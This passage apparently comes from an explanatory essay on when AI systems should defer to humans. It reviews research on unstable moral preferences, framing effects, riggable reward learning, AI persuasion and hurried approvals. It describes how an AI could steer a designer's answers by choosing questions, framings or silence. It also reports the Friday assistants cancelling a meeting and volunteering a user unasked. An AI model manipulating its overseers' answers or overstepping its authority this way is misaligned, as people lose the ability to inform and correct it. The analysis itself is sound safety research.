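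In the noise experiment, the starting figure changed how much money students wanted but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They had a fairly steady idea of how unpleasant the noise was, but not of how much money would make up for it. Value ambiguity is often this kind of uncertainty about trade-offs. The officer may be certain that both the law and a street's goodwill matter, and still have no idea how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

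Three studies in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* indicate that people may not know whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. The human in the off-switch game only has to know whether an action is better or worse than no action, and these studies suggest that people cannot always judge even that.

### The same kidney patients, ten times

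Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether moral choices are stable by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of elderly relatives who depended on them. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

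The measure was response stability, or how often a person gives their own most common answer. Stability was about 99% on choices where nearly all participants agreed. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial choices 10–18% of the time. The individual results they list are slightly better, with 86–90% stability on the four choices that actually divided people. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100%, and in the larger of the two studies, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices. They also cite related research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants switched sides.

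Somebody who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would average about 59% stability, because one side nearly always comes up more often than the other. At 86%, something must have guided most participants' choices. But a person with 86% stability will contradict themselves on about 24% of pairs of occasions, and developers who survey people about their values usually ask only once. If the variation is independent noise, asking on three days and taking the majority would recover the person's usual answer about 95% of the time. The two extra questions would be worthwhile if the person has a usual answer worth recovering.

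The sample was small, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. Most of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and people who drop out may well be less consistent than those who stay.

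Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers change. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants took longer on every controversial choice when they departed from their usual answer, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. When asked to confirm their decision, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found the same link between slowness and instability, though it was modest. Hard choices probably cause both the hesitation and the switching, since people were least stable when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

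Inconsistent answers are a problem for an AI that follows Armstrong's advice to ask about the most revealing cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one feature against another. People also answer these questions least consistently. An AI that asked only easy questions would get dependable answers but learn almost nothing from them.

The kidney studies don't show whether people's shifting answers reflect noise, a change in their values, or the absence of a settled judgement. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that the more stable participants came to rely increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. Fatigue could explain this, since looking at one feature is less work than looking at eight, but the participants could equally have been working out what they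 cared about. An AI should discount the later answers if the participants were tired, and prefer them if the participants were clarifying their values. Other participants' answers and fitted models both kept shifting. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants' preferences may be "not well-formed yet", but the participants may also have been considering each pair of patients afresh. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

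Boerstler and colleagues also trained models on two different sessions by the same person, and these models made the same prediction about 80% of the time. Models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. This comparison understates how consistent participants were with themselves, because each single-session model learned from at most 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. Having so little data creates disagreement by itself. Even for an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only about 88% of the time.

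Both studies are only proxies for the situations that matter here. A choice between kidney patients is difficult, but everybody understands what it means to gain ten years of life or to care for an elderly parent, and the participants had made hundreds of such choices by the end. The bears are much less familiar, so answers about them might be less stable. The answers could also be more stable, but only because people remembered their first answer to such a memorable question and repeated it. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might respond differently.

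### The argument from missing values

These findings suggest an objection to deferring that would apply even if people never tired and never misread a question.

Deferring helps an AI because a person's answer depends on what the person values, as in the off-switch game. If in some new situations the person has no relevant value before the AI asks, the answer there does not depend on one, and deferring does not help in the way the game describes.

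Suppose the AI thinks that making the bears is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the designer, so acting at once and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If she has a settled view and reports it perfectly, asking her is worth 5. If she reports it correctly 86% of the time, asking is worth 3.6. If her reply depends only on whether she happens to think of pets or of brain tissue, and that is unrelated to what the bears are worth, asking is worth 0, even though she would answer as confidently as in the other cases.

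The last figure assumes that the bears have some value for her that her reply fails to reflect. That value might depend, for example, on whether they would make her miserable, or on what she would conclude after a year of thought. A stricter version of the premise is that no such value exists. The AI then can't calculate what asking is worth, because there is nothing to put in the place of *U* in the off-switch game's payoff table. The objection holds either way, but if the value exists, the AI might be able to find it by some better method than asking her immediately.

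The claim that values are missing is the weaker of the two premises, and the evidence supports it only for some questions. Even on the hardest kidney choices, people's answers were far from random. Most students could rank the keyboard above the trackball, and most people could presumably say at once that bears in constant pain would be unacceptable. New situations also usually resemble old ones in the respects that matter. So the argument applies only when familiar considerations conflict and the person has never had to weigh them against each other, and it does not show that asking people about other new situations is useless.

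### Can an answer create the value it reports?

One reply is that the designer's answer counts because she gave it, whether or not it describes a value she already had. When the third umpire calls a strike, the pitch counts as a strike in the game. A patient may form a preference between two treatments during the consultation and still be entitled to the one she picks. On this view, the AI should defer because the decision is hers, even if she might have decided otherwise on another day.

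This is persuasive for decisions that mainly affect the person making them. Accepting it also means giving up the original argument, in which a machine asks because it expects better results. Nobody can expect better results from an answer that is right by definition. An AI would need a separate reason to respect people's authority, such as a rule that places deference above its other goals.

The designer's authority also has limits. She can settle what she wants, but not whether the bears suffer or what the public should have to put up with. Boerstler and colleagues raise a similar point about people who switch their choice between two kidney patients because they are indifferent, since the patients still care who gets the kidney.

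If answering a question creates a value, anyone who influences the answer helps create that value. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who applied this idea to informed consent. A doctor who describes the options helps build the patient's preference, and MacLean thinks she should do so consciously while taking care not to dominate the patient. He offers no simple rules for this. An AI explaining the bears to its designer would be in the doctor's position, and could deliberately steer the designer if it had an interest in the result.

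### Would reflection settle it?

Armstrong said only that he needed more thought and more information to judge the bears. Perhaps a designer who learned whether the bears could suffer, and took a month to think, would reach a firm view, and the AI should wait for that instead of taking her first response.

This must be partly right, because she lacks some of the facts. An AI that could establish whether the bears feel pain should do so before asking anybody about ethics. Some evidence also suggests that preferences can settle with practice. Slovic reports that economists tried hard to make people's choices between gambles agree with the prices they put on them. Stronger incentives and better controls left most of the inconsistency in place, but two groups of researchers removed it in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

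People who lose money whenever their answers conflict will learn to make them agree, but they could do so in several ways, so their consistency doesn't show that they have discovered a view they held all along. A designer who had misjudged the bears wouldn't learn this from a market, either. Repetition without such penalties achieved less. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students heard a sample of unpleasant noises and then priced the noises nine times. Those who had started with a high figure never converged with those who had started with a low one. When students bid against one another in groups in an auction, the bids within each group grew closer together, but around whichever arbitrary level that group had started from.

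Ethical reflection differs from repeated pricing because people can notice that an analogy is misleading and drop it. How much this helps depends on whether people who start from different analogies end up agreeing. Suppose one designer thinks first of pets and another thinks first of brain tissue. If both would reach the same verdict after a month of reflection, that verdict is a good candidate for the value the AI was looking for. If they would reach opposite verdicts, reflection gives each a firm opinion but doesn't show that it was implicit in their values from the start. Armstrong's remark that people's extensions of their values depend on chance but are seldom stupid suggests an intermediate outcome, in which reflection eliminates the worst options and leaves several defensible ones.

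Even then, a carefully considered answer is more useful to the AI than a quick yes or no. Slovic quotes his own work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, who wanted people running environmental surveys to act like architects building a defensible value, not archaeologists digging one up. They recommended dividing a complicated question into parts and combining the answers systematically. The AI could ask separately about the bears' capacity to suffer, the use of human tissue and the deception of shareholders, so that one vivid analogy doesn't decide everything. The designer would still have to say how much each part counts, and in the kidney studies the weights people gave to different considerations shifted from session to session. She would also need time, which an AI with an urgent decision may not be able to give her.

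### "I don't know" as an answer

A person without a view can say so, and this may be the most useful thing she can tell the AI. It tells the AI that its uncertainty comes partly from her not having a view, so rephrasing the question is unlikely to resolve it.

Hearing "I don't know" is worth the interruption only if it changes what the AI does. In the earlier example, the AI chooses between a gamble that scores 10 under reward A and 0 under B, and a compromise that scores 6 under both. With equal weights, the AI already prefers the compromise, and "I don't know" gives it no reason to change. But if A has 62% of the weight because it fits the training data slightly better, the AI will gamble. If the designer then says she is torn between A and B, the AI has grounds to doubt A's small advantage, and it will switch to the compromise once A's weight falls below 60%.

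The AI must not confuse "I can't tell" with "I don't mind". A designer who doesn't mind has left the AI free to pick either option, but one who can't tell may think the choice matters enormously, and would want the AI to hold back or keep both possibilities open. She might accept making three bears under careful observation, but not making thousands. The kidney studies offered only two patients to choose from, so an indifferent participant and an agonised one would have shown the same pattern of switching.

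People also seldom volunteer that they have no view. The gamblers in Las Vegas readily named prices, and students who had no fixed value for an unpleasant noise stated one to the cent. An approval request makes the problem worse if its only buttons are "yes" and "no". A designer can add an "I'm not sure" button, but someone who formed a preference a moment ago may feel sure and never press it.

The AI can look for other signs of doubt. A long pause before an answer is a weak sign, and a different answer a week later is a stronger one. The same answer a week later is less informative, because people remember what they said and try to be consistent. Comparing different people avoids that problem. The AI could describe the bears to twenty of the company's staff, mentioning pets first to a random half and brain tissue first to the rest, and give everyone the same facts by the end. If nine of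 one group approve and two of the other, the staff as a whole have not yet made up their minds, even though most of them gave a clear answer.

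## Answers shaped by the way the question is asked

An AI can see how much its description of the semi-sentient teddy bears affects people's answers by trying different descriptions on different people. If it uses only one, it will get a clear answer and may never learn that another description would have reversed it. It may also know this and pick the description that leads to the answer it prefers.

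### Four ways to influence an answer

The AI can influence an answer through its choice of question. A designer might refuse to let the company sell the bears but agree to let the shareholders keep the ones they have, so whether she seems to approve of the bears depends on which of these the AI asks about. The wording matters too, since "grown partly from cloned human brain tissue" and "partly biological" can describe the same toy. So does the information that comes with the question. The AI might mention how well the bears comfort lonely people but omit that nobody has checked whether they feel pain. The exchange may also change the designer. If the AI lends her a bear for a month so that she can judge it, she may grow fond of it and answer later questions about the bears differently, whoever asks them.

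None of these requires intent. An AI that picked its words at random would still influence the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence without mentioning intent. Under its definition, an AI influences what a person wants if those wants develop differently than they would have had the AI done nothing. One of the paper's examples is a recommender system that optimizes only for the immediate response. It shows clickbait because clickbait gets the best such response, and its users lose faith in its recommendations, an effect that played no part in the system's choice.

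Steering someone towards a particular answer is different, because the system then chooses its questions based on the answers it expects them to produce. Even this can happen without a deliberate plan. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of finished responses, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this may lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A model trained on approvals could likewise come to favour whichever phrasing people tend to approve.

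The argument for deferring doesn't account for lasting changes in the person being asked. Good's theorem about free information assumes that asking a question changes only what the agent believes. Neth notes that Rob might change what Alice wants by proposing a hotel, and that Rob might then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy, but Neth sets the problem aside.

### When choosing the question means choosing the value

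Stuart Armstrong's argument concerns an AI that can foresee the answers. Suppose it is considering two questions for the designer:

- If the bears proved to be as contented as well-kept dogs, would it be acceptable to make them as companions?
- Would it be acceptable to grow a product for sale from cloned human brain tissue?

Both questions are fair, in that they are short, relevant and free of falsehoods and loaded words. But a designer with no settled view may well say yes when the question makes her think of pets and no when it makes her think of a trade in human tissue. The AI learns from her answer, and the two answers would teach it different values. If it can predict both answers, it chooses which value to learn by choosing the question, and the designer only approves that choice. Combining the questions would not solve the problem, because the AI would still decide which comparison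 came first and whether to mention servants or medical research as well.

The argument applies only when the designer has no settled view and forms her preference while answering. It also depends on the AI predicting her answer accurately. If the AI can predict the answer with certainty, asking gives it no new information, so its only reason to ask would be that it needs her authority.

To fix this, Armstrong proposes that people teach the AI which questions are manipulative. Developers would give it questions and answers labelled as manipulative or acceptable, and the AI would prefer questions that resemble the acceptable ones. It could refine the distinction by inventing more examples and asking people to label them. But it would have to present those examples without manipulating anybody, which requires the understanding it is trying to acquire. Even the question "Is it manipulative to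 mention pets?" can be worded in ways that influence the answer.

Armstrong thinks the repair could help at first, but a sufficiently capable AI could eventually get either answer about the bears using only questions that are acceptable by its labels. It would also know that it could have obtained different labels. He argues that people would then have nothing left to teach it, because it would either already know each lesson or know that it could have got people to teach it the opposite. It would have to use its own judgement to extrapolate from everything it had learned, including about manipulation. He would add extra caution at the end, and suspects that an AI that merely modelled human caution would not be cautious enough.

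This conclusion is more convincing about learning than about control. A designer whose answers are predictable can no longer inform the AI, but she can still stop it, because her authority to do so doesn't depend on her answers being unpredictable. Armstrong's AI can also get any answer from a given person by apparently fair means, which is a much stronger ability than being persuasive on average.

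### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) puts the problem in mathematical terms. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child will score 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest score will ask the mother and learn nothing about which career is right.

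A learning process is riggable if the learner's own actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. Let *h* be a complete history of the learner's actions and observations, π the policy it follows, and *R* a candidate reward function. The learner's expected reward function is a weighted mix of the candidates:

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | π) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> P(*R* | *h*) *R*.

The process is unriggable if, at every stage, this mix is the same whatever policy the learner follows from then on. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother produces the banker's reward and asking the father produces the doctor's.

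Now suppose that asking the mother loses a point whichever career is right. Asking her then scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. The child still asks her, because 9 by the banker's standard is better than 1 by the doctor's. The child accepts a certain loss by both standards in order to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will behave like this after some relabelling of its rewards, and that an unriggable process never will.

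An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker", but whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the goal. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the goal and the answers are only evidence of those facts:

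P(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*),

where μ is a possible state of the world. If both parents always agree, asking either of them simply tells the child which world it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI's instructions are to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If they are to maximise whatever that person would have written had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by forging the message. They tested this idea in a small grid world where an agent could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. The agent could first visit a parent to ask which of the two to become, and it lost 0.1 points with each step. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it met. A counterfactual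 agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, and both agents are scored against that goal below.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
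| Each equally likely to say either | Visits the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Visits the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent goes to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because the answer counts only once she has given it. In the second, it avoids both parents. Until somebody answers, it gives each goal a weight of one half, so the money is worth 5 to it, and asking would reduce the highest value it can expect to 1. An AI can therefore rig its learning by staying silent, for example by not mentioning the bears to a designer who would object to them.

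Armstrong and colleagues say that the uninfluenceable version would require developers to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging means giving up the corrections that were much of the reason for asking people. In the experiment, the mother's answer is correct only because the researchers decided that it would be. Developers of the AI chief executive would likewise have to decide whose answer counts, and to which question, before anyone had thought of the bears. There may also be no fact about what the designer would have said about the bears had the AI never existed, because without the AI there would have been no bears to ask about.

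### Why no formula identifies legitimate influence

A more permissive approach would allow some influence and forbid only the wrong kind. Carroll and colleagues examined whether a formal standard could separate the two. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him if it has at least three rounds.

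In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has more energy, she favours being nudged even when she is tired. The possible actions, the scores and the way the person changes are identical to those in Bob's case. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat both cases the same way.

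Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Bob's conversion is acceptable if the AI is judged by what he wants at the end. Judging it by what the person wanted at the start would protect Bob but leave Diana on the couch. If Bob was already a believer when the AI met him, this standard would also lead it to pull him back whenever he began to change his mind. The strictest standard lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Under that standard, the AI would not act in either Bob's or Diana's case.

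One might object that the examples leave out whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the problem depends partly on an incomplete description, but think that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of when influence is legitimate, and an AI might learn to do the same.

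Armstrong's fix would rely on this kind of human judgement, but people's answers depend on when they are asked. Bob would call the conspiracy material manipulative before he saw it and fair afterwards. The most trustworthy labels would come from people the AI had not yet influenced, and such people will be harder to find as more people use the AI.

### How far AI can move an opinion

Research on persuasion gives some idea of how close current systems are to choosing people's answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four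 of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals, were paid to research them and could win a £1,000 prize.

The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

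The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

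The evidence about moral judgements is thinner. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) examines two dilemmas about killing one person to save several. After reading a model's counterarguments, 32% of the participants reversed their judgement on one dilemma and 37% on the other. The study did not test counterarguments from people. Some participants would probably have switched anyway, as people sometimes do when they face the same dilemma twice.

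*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. This is a particular problem for approval requests, because a proposal always reveals what the AI favours, while a clarification query can leave that out.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about clarification queries. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade, while a clarification query may be a single sentence from a system that is not trying to change anyone's mind. Keeping the query short may not fully prevent influence. The AI limited to human-length messages still moved opinions by about 10 points, although it was trying to persuade and had about six turns. People may also be easier to sway about the bears than about public policy. The AI's lead over human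 persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4).

The results also do not show that an AI can decide what a particular person will say. About half of the opponents did not end up in favour, even after a conversation designed to convert them. To rig the answer, however, an AI only needs to make the one it prefers more likely. If it will score 10 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", raising the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 60% gains it an average of 0.9 points each time it asks.

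Most of the influence wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore seems to change people little in the long term. But an AI that records someone's answer on the day may keep acting on an opinion the person no longer holds. Asking again months later would reveal some of these cases, if the decision can wait that long.

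### Asking under opposed framings

Armstrong suggests that when the way to extend a value depends on how somebody presents the problem, the AI should accept that several extensions are possible, take a conservative mix of them and stop expecting to learn more. A practical rule is to ask the question under opposed framings, such as pets and brain tissue. The AI would learn from people's verdict only if it was the same each time, and would otherwise proceed as if they had said "I don't know".

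This works well with the two parents, because a child who must ask both, and may adopt a goal only if they agree, gains nothing by choosing whom to ask first. But the framings have to be fixed in advance or chosen by someone other than the AI. An AI that picked its own could use the comparison with pets and a weak objection as its two framings, then report that people approved under both.

The AI also must not benefit from disagreement. In the grid world, the agent without an answer split its weight between the two goals and went for the money. If an AI wanted to make the bears and could act on its best guess whenever people disagreed, it would have a reason to look for ways of framing the question that divided them. Requiring it to hold off after a disagreement removes that incentive, but gives an AI that would rather do nothing a reason to look for divisive framings.

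Asking one person both questions is a weak test, because people try to stay consistent with their first answer. Asking two people one question each is not much better, because answers can vary even when the question stays the same, as in the kidney studies, so two conflicting answers may be noise. With 20 people for each framing, 12 approvals under one and 8 under the other could easily be chance, while 16 and 4 almost certainly would not be. Taking up 40 people's attention is reasonable for a policy on semi-sentient toys but not for one trader's stall.

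Nobody seems to have tested this method on an AI's questions about values, and it may be too strict. A clever enough framing can make almost anything look bad, so an AI that demanded agreement under every framing might never get an answer. Somebody would have to rule out the unfair framings, which again requires deciding what counts as manipulation.

An AI that could predict both answers, as Armstrong imagines, could apply the rule without asking anyone. It would foresee that the designer's verdict on the bears depended on how the question was asked, and treat the matter as unsettled. The AI would still be extrapolating by its own judgement, but it could not simply pick the verdict it preferred. People would occasionally have to ask some of the questions themselves to check its predictions.

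### Letting someone else write the questions

The AI could also have the question worded by a person or team who did not know which answer it preferred. It could then no longer choose the phrasing or overwhelm the designer with claims, which seems to be its main advantage over human persuaders. The writers would have their own biases, and the debaters' results show that people can be persuasive too, but writers with no stake in the answer have no reason to make their errors all favor the same one.

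The AI would still supply most of the facts. If it reported that the bears were contented but not how it had found out, the writers might unknowingly pass on its slant. It would also choose which cases to send, so it could start with a bear for a dying patient, whom few people would refuse, and then treat the answer as a precedent for selling bears to everyone. A very capable AI might even predict how the writers would phrase each case, though predicting both the writers and the designer is harder than predicting the designer alone.

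Independent writers could also draft the opposed framings and assign them to people at random. The AI would then have little control over how people heard about the bears, but it could still avoid the subject, like the agent that visited neither parent. Someone else therefore needs to be able to raise it, and to do that they need access to the AI's plans before it carries them out.

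## Decisions that cannot wait for an answer

Opposed framings, independent writers and a second conversation a week later all take time. An AI chief executive planning a new toy can probably wait a month. The police AI may have an hour before a street market opens, and an automated car with an obstacle in its lane has a few seconds. As the time shrinks, the person being asked can no longer gather facts and talk to others, then has to answer in a hurry, and finally can't answer before the system has to act.

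### Hurried moral judgements

People in a hurry might give a different kind of moral answer, as well as a less informed one. The psychologist Joshua Greene's influential theory is that people automatically reject harming one person to save several, and that only slower reasoning can overrule this reaction. The theory therefore predicts that people under time pressure will make fewer of what psychologists call utilitarian judgements, which favour saving the larger number. Some early experiments supported this prediction, though one had only 67 participants.

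Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States (*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 2016). Half had to judge each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The figures are the shares of participants who approved of the harm.

| Dilemma | Within 35 seconds | After 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
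| Divert a runaway trolley from five people to one | 66% | 59% |
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley | 25% | 15% |
| Divert deadly fumes from three patients to one | 59% | 55% |
| Throw an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference between the averages could easily be due to chance. Under Greene's theory, haste should have the strongest effect on dilemmas that involve physical force, like the footbridge, but hurried participants were more willing to push the stranger.

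Thirty-five seconds may not rush people much, though. Tinghög and colleagues confirmed that deadlines make people rely on intuition, but with a separate puzzle and a seven-second limit. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024) allowed eight seconds, including reading time, and also found no effect on the type of choice, but with 53 participants it could have missed a moderate one. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between hurried and delayed moral judgements. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found the reverse of what the theory predicts. Among 119 Japanese students, utilitarian judgements fell from 53% when they answered quickly to 44% when they deliberated and 37% after a group discussion.

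These results show no dependable direction in which haste shifts people's answers, so an AI can't use them to correct for it. They also don't establish that hurried answers are as good as slow ones. Most of the studies compared the average answers of two groups, and those averages would match even if haste made a fifth of the people switch one way and a fifth the other. Detecting such switches would require asking the same people the same questions several times, with and without a deadline, and comparing how consistent their answers were.

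### Hurried approvals

An approval request shows the AI's proposal to a hurried person, who may simply adopt it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second limit for half the images.

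In 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a medically important threshold when working alone ended up on the wrong side, as the AI did. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so time pressure did not make these errors more common. It may have made them larger, since they averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases that difference could be luck. Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts sometimes judge the same image differently the second time, and the experiment had no second round without the AI for comparison.

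Across all the images, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), they averaged 0.55 with the countdown and 0.49 without. This was reasonable on the whole, because the AI reduced the hurried experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens in a logic puzzle. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In the first experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without a clock on the screen. When they saw the recommendation from the start, they followed 51% of poor recommendations without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could be chance. In the second experiment, 316 people had either a clock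 or no clock throughout, and this time the clock clearly increased the share of poor recommendations they followed.

The first experiment probably understated the effect, because people who had worked under a time limit kept hurrying after it ended. An AI that rushes an officer over one question may therefore get rushed answers to the next few, even if those questions could have waited.

Making people answer before they see the recommendation seems to make them less likely to follow a poor one. In the first experiment, hurried participants who answered first followed 42% of the poor recommendations instead of 56%, and the difference was in the same direction in the second experiment. But they took 56 seconds per puzzle instead of 39, and an urgent decision may not allow the extra time.

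The time limit in the first experiment lowered the catch rate from 49% to 44%. If Alice's catch rate fell by that much and she still approved every good hotel, the doubtful Rob would gain 3.5 points rather than 3.9 by asking her. A hurried answer would still be much better than none. However, the pathologists and puzzle-solvers had all the information they needed, and their questions had correct answers. A designer who has just heard of semi-sentient teddy bears and has one minute to decide has no time to find out whether the bears can suffer.

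### When nobody answers

A decision has an outcome even if no reply arrives in time. The off-switch game gives stopping a value of zero, so silence looks harmless as long as the robot treats it as a refusal. In the earlier example, the doubtful Rob gets 10 points on average by booking the hotel without asking, and 18 by asking an Alice who always replies and never errs. Suppose instead that she sometimes fails to reply before somebody else takes the room.

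| Chance that Alice replies in time | Value of asking if silence means "don't book" | Value of asking if silence means "book" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 10.8 |

If silence counts as a refusal, Rob does better by booking without asking whenever Alice's chance of replying is below 56%. If silence counts as permission, asking is always at least as good as booking without asking, because at worst Rob does what he would have done anyway.

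But then, when Alice is asleep or on a plane, her only protection is Rob's own estimate, which may be wrong. If hotels like this are really worth between −60 and 40 to her, each one Rob books by default loses her 10 points on average, while not booking would have lost her nothing. Whoever sets the default decides in advance whether booking a bad hotel or missing a good one is the worse mistake.

Sometimes an AI has no neutral action to take while it waits for a human to decide. A self-driving car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres a second. If something blocks its lane 200 metres ahead, a driver who has been reading has less than seven seconds to look up, understand the problem and steer. If she doesn't, the car has to brake, change lanes or carry on, and braking to a halt in fast traffic may cause a crash that steering would have avoided. Waiting longer for her to decide only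 leaves the car with fewer options. The manufacturer has to choose what the car does by default long in advance, probably without knowing what the obstacle will be.

A default does less damage if somebody can undo it. If the hotel offers free cancellation, Rob can book the room, ask Alice afterwards and still get the full 18 points, provided she replies before the deadline. The police AI cannot undo its decision, whether it closes a stall for the day or leaves it open.

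### The assistants that waited

In 2000, members of a research group at the University of Southern California began using software assistants called Fridays. Each one rescheduled its user's meetings, ordered lunch and could offer its user as a speaker. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong with the first version and how the researchers fixed it. In adjustable autonomy, a system varies how much it decides for itself and hands some decisions to people.

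The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to hand over. Once it had handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer. If a user was late to a meeting and didn't reply, Friday did nothing while it waited to hear whether to go ahead, which wasted the time of the colleagues sitting in the meeting room.

The researchers then had Friday decide alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it had learned a rule for postponing and did not account for the nuisance to the others.

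The five-minute limit was also too short for many of the questions. On average, users at their desks replied after five minutes, users with a handheld device took an hour, and decisions about whether to give a presentation took two days. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, a five-minute limit allows time for about two-thirds of the replies from desks but only 8% of those from handheld devices, so Friday would usually have interrupted handheld users without waiting long enough for their replies.

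### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues derive the rule that the system should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds how much better the person's decision would be than its own.

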